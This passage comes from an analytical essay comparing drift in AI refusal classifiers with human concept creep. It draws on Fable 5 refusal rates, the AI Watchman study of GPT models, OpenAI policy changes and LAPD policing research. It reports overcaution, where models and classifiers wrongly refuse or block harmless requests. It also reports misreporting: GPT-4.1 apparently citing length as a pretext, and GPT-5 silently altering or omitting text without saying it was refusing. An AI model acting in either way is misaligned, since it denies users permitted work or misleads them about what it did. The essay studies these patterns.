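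Wrong refusals are rare for every model, and the newest model has the fewest. The refusal rate on claude.ai fell from 0.59% with Fable 5 to 0.34% with Fable 5.1, while the handling of harmful prompts there stayed the same. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave more unsafe answers than Fable 5. Many of these answers discouraged illegal drug use but included practical detail, and Anthropic's graders were deliberately strict about them.

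The system prompt has a larger effect than most of the differences between models. For Fable 5.1, it adds 34 wrong refusals per 10,000 harmless prompts and 486 safe responses per 10,000 harmful ones. The company can change what the model refuses by editing a few instructions, and can reverse the change just as easily.

These rates can't show a long-term trend, because Anthropic changes the test between releases and rescores older models each time. The harmless prompts are also clear cases, so they leave out the borderline requests where a boundary would move first. But the rates confirm that an assistant and its classifiers can differ widely in what they refuse. Without its classifiers, Fable 5.1 refused none of these harmless prompts, yet its classifiers still blocked more defensive programming than Opus 5's did.

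### An outside record of refusals

Independent measurements over time are rare. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system called AI Watchman to make them. They chose 421 topics, such as gun policy and abortion, mostly from the research areas of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these topics and kept the same version of each throughout, so that later edits could not affect the results.

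Every two weeks, the system prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each article, using both English and Chinese versions for DeepSeek. Every week, it also sent the text to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate harm classifier that developers can use to screen content. Wikipedia articles are written in an encyclopedic tone, so they are unlikely to break a policy except through their subject.

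| System | Share of articles refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

GPT-5, the newer of OpenAI's two models, refused less than a third as often as GPT-4.1. Dai and colleagues think this confirms OpenAI's stated aim of fewer outright refusals. But GPT-4.1 gave the article's length as a reason in about 70% of its refusals, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Excluding those refusals, both models refused a little over 1% of articles. The researchers doubt that length was always the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer articles. GPT-5 also sometimes altered or left out passages without saying that it was refusing, which the refusal rate doesn't count. The apparent narrowing may therefore be mostly a change in how the models avoid a task.

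Refusals on some subjects rose instead. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and a few days later GPT-4.1's reached 30%.

These jumps involve very few articles. Each topic had about ten, and the 20% for abortion was two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The answers also vary by chance. When the researchers ran an article on anti-abortion movements 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused it 75 times, though it had not refused that article in the regular rounds. But it refused "History of abortion" in all 100 runs and a control article on skilled workers in none. The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase.

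Their cause is unknown. Texas was passing a law against distributing abortion medication that week, and news coverage of Gaza was heavy in August. Dai and colleagues present both as possible explanations. OpenAI announced no policy change on either subject.

The moderation endpoint is the only one of these systems that is purely a harm classifier, and only its refusal rate did not change over the summer. It seemed to define violence broadly, and violence accounted for about four in five of its flags. For example, it flagged a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. But its definition was no broader in September than in July. A few months is too short to rule out slow drift, and a classifier that the company changes only in announced updates cannot drift between them.

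### OpenAI after two tragedies

OpenAI's best-known changes of this kind followed deaths. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. In the following weeks, OpenAI announced parental controls, stricter rules for teenagers, and a system that would send sensitive conversations to more careful models.

In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and said that the company would relax the restrictions in most cases now that it had better tools. The announcement came only about seven weeks after the lawsuit.

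Altman's announcement promised adults more freedom, while the stricter treatment of teenagers remained. OpenAI was in effect replacing a single limit with separate ones for adults and teenagers, rather than fully returning to its earlier level of restriction. The announcement also doesn't show how often the models refused, and no public series of refusal rates on mental health covers the months before, during and after the restrictions.

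The other case concerns reports to the police. In February 2026 an attacker killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content, but had not told the police because it did not see evidence of a credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police, so a case could qualify even if the user had not named a target, a method and a time.

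OpenAI's systems had flagged the account, so the classifiers had not missed anything. Staff then applied a threshold for referral that turned out to be too high. Lowering it was a policy decision, made by people who knew exactly which case they had got wrong. They could not see mistaken referrals as clearly. A novelist whom the police visit because of a violent draft may never find out that the report came from OpenAI, and would have good reason not to publicise the visit. The number of such cases matters a great deal, because an unnecessary police visit is far worse than an unnecessary refusal.

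Outside pressure has also pushed OpenAI towards permissiveness. Dai and colleagues note that in February 2025, shortly after the change of US administration, the company announced a new emphasis on "intellectual freedom" in its moderation policies.

### Do incidents work faster than complaints?

For Fable 5, the dates are precise enough to compare.

| What prompted the change | Change | Time taken |
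|---|---|---|
| Government order of 12 June, after one bypass report | Stricter cybersecurity classifier, 1 July | 19 days |
| Complaints about biology, by 10 June | Looser biology classifier, 7 August | 58 days |
| More flags on harmless coding, from 1 July | Looser cybersecurity classifier, 1 September | 62 days |

The tightening was about three times as fast, but the loosening affected far more requests. Anthropic had promised the loosening on launch day, so complaints may not have caused it.

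Part of the difference in speed is technical. A classifier can learn to block one technique from examples of that technique, but safely allowing more biology questions requires distinguishing thousands of kinds of question. Complaints also led to quick changes when the fix was simple. Anthropic made its invisible safeguard on AI research visible soon after users objected. Two days after the launch, the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the original Fable 5 already referred to the "initial version" of that safeguard.

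But Anthropic could have responded quickly to the complaints about biology by raising the threshold in June and accepting more missed harms until a better classifier was ready. It chose to wait. In cybersecurity, it accepted more false positives at once in order to close a gap. The clearest asymmetry in the episode is that a missed harm led to an immediate fix at the expense of harmless requests, while false positives had to wait for a fix that would not reduce safety. That may well be the right policy, given how bad a biological attack could be. It also means that the range of refused requests will tend to expand suddenly and shrink slowly, and that it will stay expanded if the better classifier never arrives.

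Commercial pressure usually helps to reverse the expansion. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the September release as a sign that a more intelligent model was no longer enough, and that companies also had to address customers' concerns. A company can see in its own records how often its classifiers interrupt paying customers, even if none of them complains. It therefore has a reason to look for false positives even when *b* is close to zero. This is probably the main difference between these classifiers and the threshold model driven only by complaints.

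In June, though, the same pressure pushed towards more blocking. Anthropic could not sell its best model during the suspension, and a stricter classifier was part of what it offered to get the model back on the market. A few weeks of extra false positives would hurt the company less than being unable to sell the model.

Companies can also satisfy some customers without moving the general boundary. Anthropic lets vetted organisations use Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out plans to admit more security professionals. By November the company had expanded its programmes for both cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is a sensible way to help people with a legitimate need, but professionals are also the users best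 able to recognise a wrong block and explain the mistake, as the complaints about Opus 4.7 in April suggest. Once they have their own version, they will complain less about the one everyone else uses, and the company will have to rely more on its own audits to find out what that version wrongly blocks.

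## Is this the same process as the widening of human harm concepts?

The two processes overlap but are not the same. People and classifiers both become quicker to call something harmful when the feedback they get focuses on missed harms. But human concepts also widen through moral argument, campaigning and changes in how common harm is. These influences can affect a classifier too, but mostly through the people who write its policy, label its examples and report its mistakes.

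### How human harm concepts widen

Haslam (2016) introduced the term concept creep and applied it to abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) uses bullying to explain the two directions a concept can spread. In the 1970s, bullying meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The concept then crept horizontally to new kinds of cases, such as shunning, online abuse and the behaviour of adults at work. It also crept vertically to milder cases, such as acts that were unintentional, happened only once or targeted an equal.

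Concepts can also narrow. Haslam contrasts creep with a 1993 argument by the US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who thought that rising crime had led Americans to accept behaviour they would once have considered pathological.

Much of the evidence for creep comes from large collections of text. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, used computer models of word meaning to test whether "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" had broadened in about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. According to Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, all five words became relatively more common and some broadened. "Addiction", for instance, became less closely tied to drugs and more closely to activities such as gaming.

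Vertical creep is hard to detect through text analysis. A word that appears in more varied contexts has probably spread to new kinds of case, but that doesn't show whether the new cases are milder. Researchers had not tested "trauma" for vertical creep until *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology* (2023) developed a method for doing so. Some horizontal creep also reflects changes in the world, such as the emergence of online abuse, which nobody in the 1970s could have included in a definition of bullying.

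Psychiatric diagnosis is an important exception. Researchers combined studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, and found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and some other diagnoses did broaden. Of the human evidence, this is the closest to a test with a frozen set, because the cases stay the same while the standard changes. However, it measures only vertical creep, and Haslam, Tse and De Deyne suggest that psychiatry may have expanded more by adding new disorders.

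*Harm inflation* (Haslam, Dakin and colleagues, 2020) discusses three kinds of cause: greater cultural sensitivity to harm, changes in how common harm is, and deliberate changes of meaning for political ends. The 2016 article put most weight on sensitivity, which Haslam saw as part of a liberal moral agenda. A broader definition can help campaigners. Calling negligent parenting "abuse", for example, marks it as a problem someone should remedy.

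Surveys give the moral explanation some support. People with a broad concept of bullying also tend to have broad concepts of trauma and prejudice. They are more likely to be politically liberal and empathic, and to endorse a morality based on harm. Age makes no difference, contrary to the stereotype of oversensitive young people. These surveys compare people at one time, so they can't show what changed the concepts over decades. Harper and colleagues (2022), in *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, found that people across the political spectrum, not only liberals, take a broad view of concepts that matter to their own side.

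### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

People also widen categories that have no moral content. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots each, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. After 200 dots, that share gradually fell to 6% for some students. By the end, those students called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who continued to see equal numbers of both did not change.

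This first study was small, but Levari and colleagues got the same result when they told people that blue dots would become rarer, asked or paid them to be consistent, or made the change suddenly. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

The effect extended to judgements about harm. Another group judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see threats in faces they had earlier considered harmless. In a third task, participants acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

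*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) summarises an explanation that Levari proposed in 2022, based on range-frequency theory. According to this theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the most extreme items they have seen and partly by its rank among recent ones.

A simplified calculation shows how this could move a boundary. Suppose that colours run evenly from 0 (very purple) to 1 (very blue). Suppose also that a person averages a dot's position in this range with the share of recent dots that were less blue, and calls the dot blue if the result is at least 0.5. When both halves of the range are equally common, the boundary is at 0.5. When only 6% of dots come from the blue half, a dot at 0.35 is bluer than about 66% of recent dots. The average of 0.35 and 0.66 is just over 0.5, so the person now calls this dot blue.

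Levari tested the explanation by also widening the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position, and the effect shrank or disappeared. But *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes experiments in which the effect appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's. Rank and range alone would not predict that difference, so what people have learned about a subject probably matters too.

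The change may affect perception as well as word use. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) replicated the shift in what people call blue. In a separate task, people judged how similar colours were without naming them, and their judgements changed when 90% of the colours came from one category.

A classifier that blocks a fixed share of traffic shows a similar widening, because whether it blocks a post depends only on the post's rank. As harmful posts become rarer, it blocks more harmless ones, even without complaints or retraining. A classifier with a fixed threshold and unchanged scores would not do this, because a post's score does not depend on the posts around it.

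### What happens when people learn about their mistakes

The participants in Levari's experiments never learned whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with and without feedback. They analysed the answers of 51 people, who each judged 600 dots in both conditions. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end, and then the share dropped to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier experiments. When they got feedback after every dot, they called fewer of them blue.

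Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and try to compensate. People who get feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false positives, so they become more reluctant to say "blue". The complaint-driven threshold described earlier also rose when harm became rarer.

Feedback that exaggerates misses can have the opposite effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such experiments. In one, researchers falsely told people searching for rare targets that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses, and the searchers then reported more targets. In the other, people examining mammograms for signs of cancer received summaries that exaggerated their misses, and they became too ready to report cancer.

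These experiments are the closest human parallel to retraining on reports of missed harms. People changed their standard because they were misled about their own mistakes, though no one was trying to change what counts as cancer. The researchers gave false feedback, however, whereas a company's reports can mislead even when they are all true.

Ordinary machine learning does not reproduce Levari's effect. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network with a short memory on a sequence that was balanced at first and then contained only 10% of one category. When they tested it on similarly imbalanced data, it found 61% of the rare items, and 99% of the items it labelled as rare were correct. The network had come to underuse the rare category. Albrecht and Spektor expect this from any model that maximises accuracy, unless its developers add something like class weights.

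When harm becomes rarer, people who get no feedback tend to widen the category, while a classifier trained on representative, correctly labelled data tends to narrow it. When a classifier widens the category after retraining on missed harms, the cause is the lack of harmless examples in its new data, not the rarity of harm.

The human effect could still enter a classifier through its reviewers. If a classifier automatically removed nearly all obvious hate speech, reviewers would see few clear cases. If nobody checked their decisions, they might start to label milder posts as hate speech, and the next version would learn from those labels. The effect might also reverse when user reports fill the queue with serious violations.

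None of these experiments tested content moderators, who have written policies and far more practice than students judging dots. Caruso and colleagues also note that people without feedback did not reliably widen their standard in several realistic search tasks. But harmful posts are rare in random audit samples, so reviewers might still widen the category if they get no feedback. They might instead overlook harm. In visual search experiments, making targets rare raised the share that people missed from about 10% to 30% or 40%. A company could check for both errors by mixing in posts whose correct labels it already knows.

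### How complaints change what police do

Complaints can also change how officials behave without changing their beliefs about right and wrong. In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied the Los Angeles Police Department after a scandal over an anti-gang squad. From 1998, every complaint against an officer automatically led to an internal investigation. By 2002, arrests per reported crime had fallen by 40%, and officers called their new approach "drive and wave".

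In Prendergast's model, an officer decides whether to deal with a suspect and whether to use excessive force. The suspect may complain about force, and the victim may complain if the officer does nothing. Even an officer who intends to behave properly runs some risk that an encounter will get out of hand. This officer deals with the suspect only if

net reward from acting + expected penalty for doing nothing ≥ expected penalty from an encounter that goes wrong.

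Suppose that a penalty costs the officer 100 points, that one proper encounter in ten goes wrong, and that a suspect's complaint then leads to a penalty 10% of the time. The expected penalty for acting is 1 point. If doing nothing leads to a penalty 1% of the time, its expected penalty is also 1 point. Acting also brings a net reward of half a point, so the officer acts. If suspects' complaints become twice as likely to lead to a penalty, the expected penalty for acting rises to 2 points, and the officer does nothing. If victims' complaints also become twice as likely to lead to a penalty, the expected penalty for doing nothing rises to 2 points too, and the officer acts again.

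The expected penalties affect the threshold here in the same way as how bad each error is. But the officer weighs how badly each mistake would affect them personally, which may differ greatly from the harm the mistake does to other people.

Several comparisons support Prendergast's account. Arrests per crime hardly changed at the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, even at stations surrounded by areas the city police patrolled. Narcotics arrests by the city police fell by 44%, compared with 29% for serious crimes that have victims. This fits the model, since drug offences usually have no victim to complain about inaction. But arrests for violent crimes fell about as much as arrests for less serious ones, which fits the model less well.

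The change also reversed. A federal agreement required the department to resolve complaints within five months, and investigators finished only about half on time, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. In November 2002 the department therefore let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. Arrests per crime returned to their 1998 level by 2006, although the rate for serious crimes regained only half of what it had lost. Street stops rose by 70% and the use of force per crime by 35%.

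If an arrest corresponds to a block, the asymmetric feedback in Los Angeles worked in the opposite direction from the feedback that prompted this inquiry. People who believed that the police had mistreated them could complain effectively, but people harmed by police inaction mostly could not, so officers acted less. Prendergast's earlier paper *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* (2001) describes the general risk that officials under outside scrutiny will worry too much about investigations and change their behaviour to avoid them.

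The direction of drift thus depends on which mistake somebody is able and willing to report.

| Setting | Mistakes that draw more complaints | Mistakes that draw fewer | Expected drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles police after 1998 | Wrongful treatment of suspects | Ignored crimes | Fewer arrests |
| Public posts with a wide audience | Missed harms | Wrong removals | More blocking |
| AI assistant, ordinary users | Wrong refusals | Harmful help that the user wanted | Less blocking |
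| AI assistant, outside safety tests | Missed harms | Wrong refusals | More blocking |

The rows about classifiers are predictions from the model, and other forces can outweigh complaints. Meta's narrower enforcement since 2025, for example, followed a decision by its chief executive.

### Which new cases join, and whether they leave

People often extend a harm concept to something that looks different but seems wrong for the same reason. As violent bigotry declined, concepts of racism came to include "implicit" prejudice. A biased hiring decision looks little like a violent attack, but someone can argue that both treat people unjustly because of their race. Others can reject the comparison and give their reasons.

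A retrained classifier can take in new cases because they share words or other features with reported ones. For example, harmless posts containing the word "gay", such as a film festival notice, can get higher scores even though nobody has argued that they are wrong in the same way as abuse. The two processes can still overlap. The dot experiments show that people also move boundaries without any argument, and a classifier built on a language model may pick up similarities of purpose. If a company writes a policy against a new kind of harassment and generates training examples from it, people's moral comparison also shapes the classifier.

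The direction of widening differs too. Vertical creep brings in milder harms, but lowering a classifier's threshold brings in items that it rates as less likely to be harmful. These may be the same items when mild insults are also ambiguous. In the earlier example of angry posts that mention a weapon, though, the newly blocked posts were a mix of real threats and harmless remarks, so the classifier had not learned to recognise a milder kind of threat.

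A company can restore a classifier's old boundary exactly by reloading an earlier version, but nobody can do this with the public meaning of "trauma", which survives in laws, textbooks and the way people understand their own lives. The practical difference is smaller if the company keeps every old report in its training data. Anthropic has loosened Fable 5's classifiers after tightening them, but it did so through new rules and training, not because the pressure eased.

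Experiments show that people's categories can be both flexible and persistent. Levari and colleagues narrowed the category "blue" by making blue dots more common, but they did this in a separate study and did not test whether a category that had already widened would return to its earlier range. In Lyu and colleagues' study, people who first did the task with feedback kept some of their stricter standard for "blue" after the feedback stopped. When the task used shapes instead of colours, this carry-over prevented the usual widening. The evidence that the effects of feedback can outlast it therefore concerns a category that had narrowed.

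### Where the moral motives are

A classifier has no moral motive, but training on one-sided examples can still widen its boundary. This happened when Phan and colleagues took a network that predicted the behaviour of simulated physical systems and retrained it on its misses.

The people who supply the examples, however, may act out of moral concern. Someone who reports a death threat may want to protect its target, while someone else reports a post because it is annoying. People don't report a mistake just because they can see it, so moral concern may help create the gap in report rates. If moral outrage leads people to report most missed threats, while wrongly blocked authors don't bother to report the error, then morality has contributed to the drift.

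Reviewers can add their own moral judgements when a policy leaves room for interpretation. A company also makes a value judgement when it decides that a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false positive. It intends the extra blocking that follows from that decision, but not the further blocking that happens because one-sided reports distort the scores.

Policy writers have the most direct influence, and their own concepts may be widening. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include effects on mental wellbeing. It takes no position on whether this is progress. If a company adopts the broader meaning in its rules, a classifier trained on those rules will block more because human ideas have changed.

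The phrase "without any moral motive" is therefore accurate for the classifier but usually wrong for the whole system around it. It is more defensible to say that the category can widen without anyone intending it. A user who reports a real threat wants the platform to remove it and doesn't intend to block harmless posts that resemble it.

### One process or two?

The best argument that the two processes are the same is that people also learn many concepts mainly from examples and corrections. Victims and campaigners may publicly criticise someone who fails to recognise abuse, while someone who calls an ordinary disappointment "trauma" may never hear an objection. If so, people also get one-sided feedback on their errors, partly because of moral concern. This is plausible, but researchers would have to measure how often people challenge each kind of mistake to test it.

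Human concepts may also produce their own evidence, as a classifier does when a company stores the posts it blocks as examples of harm. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a proposed cycle in which high estimates of mental illness lead to awareness campaigns, the campaigns encourage people to interpret hardship as illness, and the next estimates are higher still.

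The case against is stronger, because reviewers can check a classifier's blocks against the written policy and find that 70% of the blocked angry posts are harmless. There is no equivalent policy for what "trauma" should mean. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) describes two rival accounts of the growing attention to harm, one as recognition of suffering that people used to ignore and the other as oversensitivity. Counting errors can't show which account is right, because what counts as an error depends on which account you accept.

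Levari and colleagues note that a shopper who can't find yellow bananas may sensibly accept speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault just because violent crime has fallen. A harm classifier that is supposed to apply a fixed policy is in the officer's position. A society reconsidering what it owes to people who suffer differs from both the shopper and the officer, since it may have good reasons to change the standard itself.

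So the human evidence supports the prediction that feedback dominated by misses will widen a classifier's category of harm, but it does not justify attributing that widening to society's growing sensitivity to harm. To investigate the cause, a company can take items that an old version allowed and a new one blocks, and give them to reviewers who don't know either decision. If the reviewers still label the items harmless under the original policy, the classifier has drifted. If they now consider the items harmful, and other reviewers labelled the same items harmless years ago, the human standard has probably moved as well.
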